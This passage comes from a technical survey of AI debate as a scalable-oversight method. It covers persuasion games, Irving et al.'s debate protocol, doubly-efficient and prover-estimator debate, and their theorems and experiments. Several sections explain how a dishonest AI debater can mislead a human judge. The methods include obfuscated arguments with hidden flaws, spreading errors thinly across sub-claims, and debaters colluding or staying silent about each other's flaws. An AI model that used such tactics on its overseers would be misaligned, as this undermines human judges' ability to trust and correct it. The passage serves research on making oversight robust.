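All five aspects count equally, yet 2 is a good answer to 1 and 3 is not, because the second debater's choice of 3 implies that 2 was not in his favour. Glazer and Rubinstein work out an equilibrium in which he gives the first winning answer he has or, if he has none, the first aspect in his favour.

If debater 1 raises aspect 1 and debater 2 replies with aspect 3, the listener can infer that debater 2 could not reply with aspect 2, so aspect 2 must favour debater 1. Debater 1 then has two aspects, and three of the four possibilities for aspects 4 and 5 give him a majority, so he is right with a probability of 75%. If debater 2 replies with 4 or 5, the listener can be sure that debater 1 is right, because aspects 2 and 3 must both favour him. If debater 2 replies with 2, the probability that debater 1 is right is only 20%. Each reply proves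 one aspect for debater 2, but the listener draws very different conclusions depending on which aspect it is.

Under this rule, neither 1 nor 3 defeats the other, so whichever of them debater 1 raises first wins against the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains a pair like this.

They also asked students at Tel Aviv University about everyday versions of the problem. In one, an opponent shows that education has got worse in Bangkok, and the student may reply with one city where it has improved. Half of 38 students chose Manila, while Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels each got no more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. In a dispute over which of two television channels is better, 69% of 58 students answered a report about Tuesday with one about Wednesday rather than Thursday. Someone who skips Wednesday seems to admit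 that it favours the other side. The surveys were small, and Glazer and Rubinstein call for more experiments, but the answers suggest that people draw conclusions from what a speaker avoids.

### Judges who miss what follows

Kamenica (2019) says that work on Bayesian persuasion concentrates on decision-makers who understand how information is generated and respond to it rationally. The prosecutor has far more influence over a judge who convicts whenever a test indicates guilt, because he can order a test that indicates guilt for every defendant. She then convicts all 100 defendants and is right about 30 of them, compared with 70 if she had heard nothing.

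A judge may also understand each piece of evidence but miss how the pieces are related. For example, a witness's testimony might be twice as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. If the judge starts at 30%, this testimony raises the probability of guilt to 46%, and she acquits. Three such witnesses would raise it to 77% if they were independent. If all three are repeating what they heard from the same neighbour, together they are worth only one witness, but a judge who doesn't realise this convicts. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and a prosecutor can exploit it by calling all three witnesses without mentioning the neighbour.

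A defence lawyer can bring up the neighbour. But the judge must also see that a shared source removes the extra weight, and she may again miss this consequence of the facts. The naive buyer in the car example didn't have this difficulty. She failed to ask why the seller was silent, but she understood the grade once she saw it.

Full disclosure can leave a bounded judge no better able to answer the question. Suppose a judge wants to know whether the number of ones among four bits is odd, but can read only one bit. Even if two opposed speakers disclose all four bits, each one verified, she still has to guess. The argument for relying on interested parties applies to her only if a speaker can also show her the decisive consequence in a form she can check. For example, an opponent can refute the claim that 8,051 is prime by giving two factors for her to multiply.

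A speaker who claims that 8,053 is prime has no pair of factors to show, but the judge can learn from the opponent's silence. If the opponent wants to win and could easily find any factors, his failure to produce them is good evidence that there are none. For a number with several hundred digits, his silence is much weaker evidence, because he may be unable to find factors that exist.

Speakers can also choose facts to suit the listener. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, model firms and political campaigners who use personal data to decide what to tell each consumer or voter. They show that both speakers and listeners can benefit, and that the effects depend on how much the speakers compete and whether listeners are wary. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when speakers are honest and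 the judge decides correctly, the verdict does not determine what else she comes to believe.

Glazer and Rubinstein's results hold up better for a judge who misses consequences, because somebody else can work out the rule beforehand and the judge can follow the table of winning answers without understanding why it works. But Glazer and Rubinstein doubt that people would use such a table, since the rules of real debates have to be stated in ordinary language. In the example of the five cities, a natural rule would be that a debater must answer a city in the Far East with another city in the Far East, and any other city with one outside it. This is the best rule for replies that uses only that distinction, and it gives the wrong verdict in seven cases out of 32. A single speaker who must name two cities from the same group produces only four wrong verdicts. Adding an opponent therefore produces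 three more wrong verdicts under the ordinary-language rule, whereas under the table it prevented only one.

The debaters in that model may only prove aspects in their own favour. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a procedure without this restriction that produces no mistakes. Debater 1 names three aspects that he claims are on his side, without proving any of them, and debater 2 wins only if he can show that one of them favours debater 2. If debater 1 has a majority, he can name three aspects that his opponent cannot refute. Otherwise, at least one of his three claims must be false, and debater 2 knows which.

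The listener checks at most one aspect and doesn't have to interpret anybody's choice of words. Without an opponent, she could pick one of the three aspects and check it, but if only one were false, she would find it just one time in three. The procedure still works only if debater 2 knows the aspects and can prove the one that matters, and if the listener knows that three aspects out of five decide the case.

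## How can a debate settle a question whose argument is too long to read?

Letting an opponent choose which claim to check saved Glazer and Rubinstein's listener at most two checks, but it saves far more when an argument has thousands of steps. The debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 for training AI systems is based on this idea.

### The debate game

Two AI agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. The debates train the agents, and afterwards a user can ask an agent for its answer without holding a debate.

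Suppose a judge asks two agents, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when an agent has no further reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. It should not end when the judge first feels sure, because she might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

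The full case for an answer is a tree, in which every claim branches into possible objections and every objection into possible replies. With ten options at each turn, there are a million possible six-statement debates. The judge reads only one path through this tree, but that path is evidence about the rest because each agent chose the best branch it could find. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. Similarly, a novice can tell which of two Go players won by counting the score, without studying the moves they rejected.

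This works only if the agents stick to their line of argument. If Alice responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she should lose, because she would have abandoned Alaska. An agent needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, whereas human debating competitions penalize speakers who leave points unanswered. Judges may find this rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving argument and one dull one, and Alice shows that the dull one was misleading, the judge may still want to side with Bob.

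The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, to be answered separately for each setting.

### From NP to PSPACE

To find out what the game could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time and accepts or rejects what it reads. If H has to answer a question q alone, it can settle only problems in P. If an agent may supply some evidence x, H can settle problems in NP, where the answer is "yes" when

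there is an x such that H accepts (q, x)

An opponent adds a second condition. Alice now needs a statement x that survives every reply y:

there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts (q, x, y)

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE. This follows quickly from a standard theorem that every PSPACE problem can be written in this alternating form. For example, White can force a win in a board game if White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on.

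Like debate, an interactive proof with a single prover can settle any question in PSPACE, since IP = PSPACE, but only by turning the question into arithmetic. Debate does not need that conversion, so it can still work when some steps depend on a person's opinion.

A judge can settle a debate about how many primes there are below 2^100 by testing a single number. Alice states the total and how many primes lie in each half of the range, and these two counts must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After 100 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

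The debaters' work is much harder. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^50 steps to count the primes in a range of this size. They present their theorem, which allows debaters unlimited computation, as an analogy rather than a forecast of what trained systems will do.

### A test with six pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tested the debate game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that received only a few inked pixels from each image. With six pixels chosen at random, it classified 59.4% of the digits correctly.

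In the debates, an honest agent claimed the true digit and a dishonest agent claimed another. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify, and the judge decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The honest agent won on 88.9% of images, even though the researchers let the dishonest agent try all nine wrong digits and counted its best result. With four pixels, the judge chose the true digit on 48.2% of images when the pixels were random and on 85.2% when the agents chose them in a debate.

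The liar had to name its digit at the start. When it didn't have to, and could win with any wrong digit, the honest agent won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels. This figure is fairer to compare with the 59.4% for random pixels, because in both cases the judge was choosing among ten digits. But the experiment did not test pixels chosen by a single agent, so it does not show how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

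### A calculation with 1,024 steps

The method that works for counting primes also works for long calculations. Suppose the task is to start with 1, then multiply by 3 and keep only the last two digits, 1,024 times. The results begin 3, 9, 27, 81, 43. The correct final result is 81. Alice makes a mistake at step 700, carries it forward, and claims the final result is 91.

The judge has time for one multiplication. In each round, Alice states her result at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and Bob says which half contains the error.

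| Round | Disputed stretch | Middle step | Alice's result | Correct result | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,024 | 512 | 41 | 41 | later |
| 2 | 512 to 1,024 | 768 | 71 | 61 | earlier |
| 3 | 512 to 768 | 640 | 01 | 01 | later |
| 4 | 640 to 768 | 704 | 91 | 81 | earlier |
| 5 | 640 to 704 | 672 | 41 | 41 | later |
| 6 | 672 to 704 | 688 | 61 | 61 | later |
| 7 | 688 to 704 | 696 | 21 | 21 | later |
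| 8 | 696 to 704 | 700 | 11 | 01 | earlier |
| 9 | 696 to 700 | 698 | 89 | 89 | later |
| 10 | 698 to 700 | 699 | 67 | 67 | later |

Only the step from 699 to 700 is left. The judge multiplies 67 by 3, gets 201, and keeps 01. Alice said 11, so Bob wins. (The results repeat every 20 steps, so a reader can check the table without doing all 1,024 multiplications.)

Alice could not have won by lying about the middle results. Every disputed stretch starts with a correct result and ends with a false one. If her middle result is correct, the same is true of the later half, and if her middle result is false, it is true of the earlier half. The single step left at the end must therefore be false. If Alice had been honest throughout, Bob would have lost wherever he pointed. A million steps would take 20 rounds and a billion would take 30.

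An honest debater has to do much more work than the judge. An honest Alice must carry out the whole calculation once and keep the results. An honest Bob must carry it out too, because he has to know whether each middle result is right. If he knew only that 91 is wrong, perhaps because he saw the answer in a book, he would have to guess which half contains the error in every round, and would guess correctly all ten times in only one debate out of 1,024. Arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate are called obfuscated arguments, and they are a serious problem for debate.

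Computer scientists also use this method to settle disputes about programs. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a protocol by Canetti and colleagues for two parties who disagree about the result of a long program. The parties compare short fingerprints of the machine's memory until they find a step where they agree on the memory before it but not after it. A referee then runs only that step.

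### Human judgment as an oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate in 2023 for tasks that contain many questions a machine cannot settle, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Their example is again a long contract, this time drafted by a language model. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but having lawyers read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive.

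A human-judgment oracle, O, answers each question "yes" or "no". The task is a set of ordinary-language instructions, M, that takes T steps to carry out, any of which may involve a query to O. The debaters may also query O, and their access to it represents their ability to predict what a person would say. Only the judge's queries count as human effort, because they go to real people.

The protocol is doubly efficient because the honest debater does little more work than carrying out M would take, and the judge does far less. The honest debater must still win against an opponent with unlimited computation. In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater might also need unlimited computation.

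*Refereed Learning* (2025) proves that a verifier with two provers, one of whom is honest, can expose the liar with a single question to an oracle, such as a person. She asks both provers for every answer the oracle would give. When they first disagree, she asks the oracle that question herself, and from then on she relies only on the prover who was right. But she still has to work through the procedure, which would take too long for a large contract.

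### Challenging one step

In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters do that work:

1. Alice writes out every step of M, including her prediction of the human answer wherever M calls for judgment.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and to the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only that step and those entries, and asks a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

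For example, suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. She gives instructions to search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Alice follows these instructions and quotes the relevant text from each study to justify her decisions. If Bob objects to the exclusion of one study, the judge only has to consider that study.

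This requires less reading than the halving method when the middle results are long. In the multiplication example, each middle result had two digits. If the task were to revise a contract 1,024 times, each would be a complete draft, and the judge would have to look through ten of them under the halving method.

The researcher could also let Alice find the plan. She would then have to justify it step by step, and Bob could challenge any part of her justification. The stated amount of work includes checking the plan but not finding it.

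### Questioning separate copies

The transcript protocol is part of a version of debate with cross-examination. The judge may read selected parts of the record, and the judge and the debaters may question copies of a debater that cannot communicate with one another. A developer can easily make such copies of a language model by running the same model again without the earlier messages.

The idea came from debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in 2019 about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. These informal debates did not work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on each. Dishonest debaters stayed vague and, when challenged, claimed to have meant whatever suited them at that point.

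Under the new rule, a debater could question a copy of the opponent taken at the moment he made a statement. The copy does not know what happened later in the debate, so he cannot adjust his answers to it. A liar is therefore likely to contradict himself unless he has settled every detail beforehand, in which case the honest debater has a fixed argument to attack. Since nobody can copy a person, the researchers proposed approximations, such as debates between teams of two. Barnes and colleagues thought the rule helped in practice.

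In theory, cross-examination also extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. The certificate for a "yes" answer to a NEXP problem may be exponentially long. Alice could never write out such a certificate for the judge, but separate copies of her can each answer a question about one small part of it.

### When people disagree

Two reviewers may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so a realistic oracle returns "yes" with some probability. Irving and colleagues noticed that a liar could exploit this by choosing the random outcomes, but they left the problem open. Each chosen outcome can look normal even when the whole sequence is very unlikely, just as one coin toss landing heads is unremarkable but twenty heads in a row should happen only about once in a million attempts.

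Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with it by making Alice state a probability at each step and having both debaters generate the outcome together. Suppose she predicts that 75% of people would call a study flawed. Alice and Bob each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, say 0.62 and 0.55. They add the numbers to get 1.17 and drop the 1. The remaining 0.17 is below 0.75, so the transcript continues as if a person had said "yes". The result is random if either debater picks at random, so neither can choose the outcome alone. If Bob thinks the 75% is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge puts the question to a sample of people.

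Small errors could still add up. If Alice shifts each of a thousand probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point, no sample of reasonable size will expose her, but the final answer may change completely. The theorem therefore requires the instructions M to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that for any other oracle O′

|P(M says yes using O) − P(M says yes using O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any question)

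Suppose a contract passes only if reviewers approve all 100 of its clauses. The contract is certain to pass if they are certain to approve each clause, but it passes only 37% of the time if they approve each one with a probability of 99%. Lowering each clause's approval probability by one point therefore moves the result by 63 points, so K is at least 63. If M instead queries only one clause, chosen at random, the same change moves the result by only one point.

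| Protocol | Work for an honest debater | Work for the judge | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, with working memory of size S | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Transcript, with questions of length l | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Transcript with uncertain answers | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

(All entries leave out constant factors.)

With uncertain answers, the method saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T. The constant factors also matter, since the published protocol calls for 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 sampled answers to the disputed question, or about 20 million even when K = 1. It needs that many because the judge has to notice an error of about a sixth of a percentage point. The formula is meant to prove that the number of samples does not grow with T, and a tighter analysis might reduce that number. If a tolerance of ten percentage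 points were acceptable, a hundred people would usually be enough.

The theorem guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. If the results are independent, repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority result raises this to about 98%.

### Steps that people can check

These theorems apply only if people could check the whole transcript given enough time. Li and colleagues therefore say that doubly-efficient debate can handle only a limited class of problems.

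*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that a series of human judgments could in principle follow an AI system's reasoning, because both are computations and, under a common assumption in computer science, each can imitate the other with only a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown may still make the argument far too long for a person to check. If a system solves a problem in 1,000 steps by using shortcuts it learned in training, and justifying each shortcut to a person takes 1,000 steps, the full transcript would have a million steps.

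The debaters could try to save work by expanding only the step that Bob disputes, which would take about 2,000 steps in total. This works only if Bob knows which of Alice's 1,000 steps is wrong. If he cannot tell, the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

The model also assumes that the debaters can predict people's answers accurately and that those answers define what is right. The theorem covers random disagreement but not mistakes that most people share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both assumptions among their open problems.

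### How much the judge has to read

Doubly-efficient debate counts the questions that people have to answer, but a judge also has to read parts of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no function f, or DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of reaching the right verdict. The debaters have unlimited computation and may write as much as they like.

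The paper proves that

DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3

where s is the number of gates in a circuit that computes f. A gate takes two bits and returns one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then its two inputs and its output. For 1,024 gates she reads 13 bits, and for a million gates she reads about 23.

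If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one in light of those before it, has fewer than 2^ℓ places where she might ever look. All n bits of the question must be among those places, so 2^ℓ must be greater than n. Letting her choose at random where to look saves at most about three bits.

The same technique can shorten any debate that a judge could settle in polynomial time. After the debate, Alice writes out, gate by gate, how the judge would have reached a verdict, and Bob challenges one gate. So for every problem in PSPACE, the judge has to read an amount that grows only with log n. Conversely, any problem that a debate can settle with this little reading is in PSPACE, if PSPACE is extended to allow some fixed advice for each length of question.

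Brown-Cohen, Irving and their co-authors say that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is right for circuits about as large as the question. If the circuit's size is the cube of the question's length, the formula gives 3 × 20 + 3 = 63 queries, which is still very few.

However, the number of bits a judge reads is a poor guide to human effort. A judge can check a gate in a moment but may need a day to decide whether a study is sound, even though the answer is a single "yes" or "no". The paper leaves human judgments and debaters with limited computation to future work, and it reports no experiments on whether debates between real language models would need so little reading.

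### Every bad argument has a refutation

All these results assume a judge who is short of time but reliable on small questions. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* offers a different reason to expect debate to work, which starts from a judge who makes mistakes. ("Factored cognition" is the idea of answering a hard question by breaking it into parts that people can handle.)

The essay builds on Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if a proposal would badly violate people's values, somebody could explain to them why. The essay calls such an explanation a defeater. A system trained only to find objections could still talk people out of good proposals, so the essay also assumes that bad objections have defeaters, as do bad replies to objections, and so on.

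In the essay's version of the game, the judge assesses each statement as it comes, assuming nobody will refute it. When an agent makes an apparently decisive refutation, it gains 1 point and the other agent loses 2. An agent that concedes loses no further points. Suppose an agent is considering a false reply that its opponent would expose if the debate continued, and there is a 90% chance that it will. The reply would gain 1 point now and lose an average of 1.8 points later, so the agent does better to concede. If the penalty were only 1 point, the same reply would gain a net 0.1 points on average.

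This reasoning fails if every argument, true or false, has some convincing false reply. Honest agents would then do as badly as liars. After a discussion with a commenter, the essay's author conceded that in that case no judge could tell honest debaters from dishonest ones, and that the essay gives little reason to prefer its scoring to a zero-sum game. The author still needs to assume that convincing lies are at least harder to find than convincing truths. Vojtech Kovarik also objects that any departure from pure competition may give agents a reason to keep quiet about each other's flaws.

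The two rationales require different things of the judge. In the multiplication example, the judge never checked that the result at step 699 was 67, but relied on it because Alice had stated it and Bob had not disputed it. If both were mistaken or working together, her multiplication would not show whether the final answer was right. She therefore has to assume that at least one debater is honest and competent, and accept unchallenged claims about calculations she will never see.

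The judge may also have to check a step without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which narrows to whether one statement about "free functors" follows from three others that both sides accept. Someone who knows basic mathematics can see that it does without knowing what a functor is. But Irving and colleagues are unsure how reliably people can check steps this way, or whether a debater could mislead them with a step that only looks logical.

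The defeater rationale does not require the judge to trust claims she cannot assess. She may be wrong at first, like the judge who preferred Bali, as long as a true correction persuades her more readily than a false one. But the essay also claims less for debate. The judge must be able to evaluate the opening answer herself after hearing the objections, which corresponds to NP, and the later rounds only protect her from being misled.

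A reply to the essay argues that the difference is smaller than it looks. If Alice's answer stands because she can rebut Bob's best objection, then the answer, the objection and the rebuttal form a small tree of claims, and the judge can check each one. But the judge still has to trust that the debaters have found the best objection.

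## What if neither debater can find the flaw?

In the calculation with 1,024 steps, Bob could lead the judge to the false multiplication because he had done every step himself. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can find the flaw, even if both know the answer is wrong.

### How the problem appeared

Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after more debates between people about physics puzzles. The debaters knew a good deal of physics and the judges knew little. Many of the first people to sign up online as judges were careless, so the researchers accepted only those who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, which meant the puzzles would still be hard for them.

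Whenever dishonest debaters found a way to win, the researchers changed the rules. In later versions, debaters listed their supporting claims instead of exchanging free text, and the debate then moved to one disputed claim. Debaters had to give up a small part of their score to choose that claim. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that an honest debater can recover those points by exposing a mistake, while a dishonest debater who gives up points to search a sound argument never finds one.

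This rule works only if the honest debater knows where to look, and Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest opponent could often prevent that. The opponent picks a sub-claim related to the answer he has to defend. It should probably be true if his answer is right, have about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong, and sound like something an honest debater would say. He then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies his answer, and defends both claims in the same way. After many repetitions, he is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that he can easily support a false answer.

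Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose the debater wants to defend a false claim F. He picks a statement A that neither side can settle, such as a claim about a distant digit of π, and asserts two things:

1. A
2. If A, then F

Suppose a debater defends a false claim F by asserting "if A, then F" and A, where A is an unsettled statement. Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, the false one is "if A, then F", and if A is false, it is A. To defend either claim (call it X), he picks another unsettled statement B and asserts "if B, then X" and "if (if B, then X), then X". Both are true if X is true, and exactly one is false if X is false. After ten rounds he has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which.

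### Why "there is an error somewhere" does not help

Another example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. Fast tests show that it is not prime but do not reveal its factors, and nobody is known to have found them. The honest debater tells the judge the result of such a test and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says the number is prime. He picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it.

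The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he could always tell which half of a range contained a factor, he could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times. So he can only say that there must be an error somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable.

Suppose a judge faces two arguments of 1,000 steps each. Every step of the honest argument is true, and the dishonest one has a single false step. If she checks a few steps of the dishonest argument at random, she will almost certainly miss the false one. Each argument's opponent tells her that some step is wrong but that he cannot find it. If she accepts this objection, she rejects honest arguments along with dishonest ones, so debate is no longer complete. If she ignores it, she accepts obfuscated arguments, so debate is no longer sound.

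The judge may still be able to settle the RSA-2048 example, and Barnes and Christiano do not think it would defeat debate. The proof about the test is short enough for a debater to search for mistakes, so his failure to find one is good evidence that the proof is correct, whereas his failure to find a factor is not good evidence that the number has none.

The researchers could not find a similar way out for their physics puzzles. Obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every part, but the same was true of many honest arguments once the debaters had put them in terms a layperson could follow. In two honest arguments that the researchers wrote out, less than half of the argument already took about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a final claim to side with the honest debater on it. An expert's own reasons may be much shorter, but they rest on concepts and experience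 the judge doesn't share. That experience may not help the expert find a mistake in an argument built from different pieces.

The evidence for this is informal. Barnes told Filan that the researchers had written a number of such arguments and looked them over, but had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can produce them at will. She was still pessimistic. She and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. A random search would find them if the argument is small, or if many of its steps would have to be false for its conclusion to be false.

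### Estimating instead of pointing

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step for people to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) lets her leave most of the argument unwritten and changes Bob's task. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to find a mistake in his estimates.

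The paper compares this to code review. A reviewer often cannot find the bug in a long program, but can tell which parts are likely to have bugs and ask for tests of them. If the programmer writes code so tangled that nobody can tell whether it works, the reviewer can give it a low probability of working, and the programmer has no good way to show that this estimate is unfair.

The debate goes as follows:

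1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or a "no", and Alice gets a small opening reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She also breaks the claim into sub-claims, which an agreed rule combines into a verdict.
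3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims. This allows him to say, for example, that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the one.
4. A random draw from Bob's estimates makes each sub-claim provisionally true or false, and the agreed rule gives a provisional verdict on the claim. Alice gains or loses points depending on how this verdict compares with Bob's earlier probability.
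5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate returns to move 2 with Bob's probability for it.
6. When the debate reaches a claim simple enough for a person to judge, the person's verdict replaces the random draw.

Alice's reward in each round is

r^k × s × (v − p)

Here p is Bob's probability, and v is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false". The sign s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise each round because r is less than 1 and k counts down from d to 0. If r is 1/4 and d is 3, the stakes are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

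Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims that all have to be true. One of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob knows that the claim is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%. He also says that exactly one sub-claim is false, so each has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with his 0%, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them.

She now picks a sub-claim and says that 90% is too low. If a person judges it at once, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages

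0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" also averages 0. Bob has defended himself without finding the flaw.

If Alice knew which sub-claim was false, she could gain by picking it and saying "too high". A commenter raised this case under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the announcement of the protocol. Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, so that Bob knows what Alice knows. He expects the protocol to fail if Alice is much stronger than Bob.

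### Stability

Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true and rests on three layers of ten sub-claims, all true. Bob gives the main claim 0% and says one of the ten sub-claims is false. He is wrong by 100 percentage points about the main claim but only by 10 about each sub-claim. He can spread the error again, to 1 point in the next layer and 0.1 points in the last, where a person judges. Each set of estimates agrees with the one before, so Alice's whole reward is 0.001 on average.

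To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be stable. Let z be the true answers to the sub-claims, and let z′ be random answers in which each sub-claim, taken alone, is wrong with a probability of at most ε. If M is the rule that combines the answers, the step is ρ-stable when, for every ε and every such z′,

P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρ × ε

When all ten sub-claims have to be true, Bob can make the verdict always wrong while each answer is wrong only 10% of the time, so ρ is 10. If a claim is instead true when most studies of a drug support it, and two thirds of them do, Bob has to reverse a quarter of the supporting studies to overturn the verdict. He must therefore be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some of them, so ρ is 4.

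The protocol sets r to 1/ρ, so the stakes grow as fast as Bob can shrink his errors. The paper then proves two guarantees. If Alice answers truthfully, can answer every sub-claim that comes up and uses only ρ-stable steps, her average reward is at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever Bob does. And for every strategy of Alice's, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average reward down to at most

(the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

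where η is a margin that Bob can make smaller by doing more work. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, an honest Alice averages at least 1/256, while an Alice who is right half the time can be held to about 1/512. A developer can therefore look at Alice's average reward to see whether training has worked.

The limit on a dishonest Alice does not depend on stability. If Alice knows the right answer but has no stable argument for it, she loses, so the protocol may reject true claims.

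The proof that Bob has a good enough strategy uses a procedure that starts with arbitrary estimates, then repeatedly finds a way Alice could profit from them and adjusts them to remove that advantage. Each adjustment brings the estimates closer to the truth, so the procedure ends after a limited number of steps, and Bob's finished strategy needs only moderately more computation than Alice's. But nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment uses the correct answers. The proof shows that a good strategy exists, but finding one is left to training. A later section describes attempts to train debaters in this way.

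The work also grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims, q, because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false sub-claims. The bound on the size of his strategy contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10^89 for 99. Alice can therefore offer only a few sub-claims at a time.

The theorem in the 2025 version was wrong. In that version, Bob's estimates could depend on whether earlier sub-claims were true, and the definition of stability used these conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as authors.

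### Barnes's objection

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Beth Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She had never doubted that a judge could avoid being fooled by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated. The hard part was to avoid being fooled without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same, and in her view the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

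Irving wrote that he agreed. The announcement says it is still an open question whether most true answers have stable arguments. The 2026 revision keeps the title but describes the protocol as mitigating the problem.

Another researcher, Jacob Pfau, doubted that the result was so minor. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realized that these arguments threaten only completeness, and that those people should change their views significantly. The protocol improves on the 2018 theorem, in which an honest Bob might need unlimited computation to answer a false argument, but it does not help a judge who needs a long, delicate argument to reach the right answer.

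Barnes thought debate might still succeed if obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Christiano had already suggested an exception, a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation.

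The other hope is a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. They would know where a flaw was in the proof that a primality test works, because they understand the mathematics well enough to see quickly whether a proposed step is right. But if the claim were that a number has no factors in some range, and it did have one, they would not know where in the range it was.

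Brown-Cohen and Irving, writing about the 2025 version, report a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. A judge would also have to recognize whether the evidence is independent, which is hard for anyone prone to correlation neglect.

Irving wanted more experiments with people, and sets of questions chosen to provoke obfuscated arguments. He thought scalable oversight experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and wanted success to be measured by whether they reach the right answer very reliably.

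### Ninety-nine papers

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In their example, Alice is an AI agent that has written a research paper, and Bob questions one of its statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose 99 papers have been published on it, and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support it.

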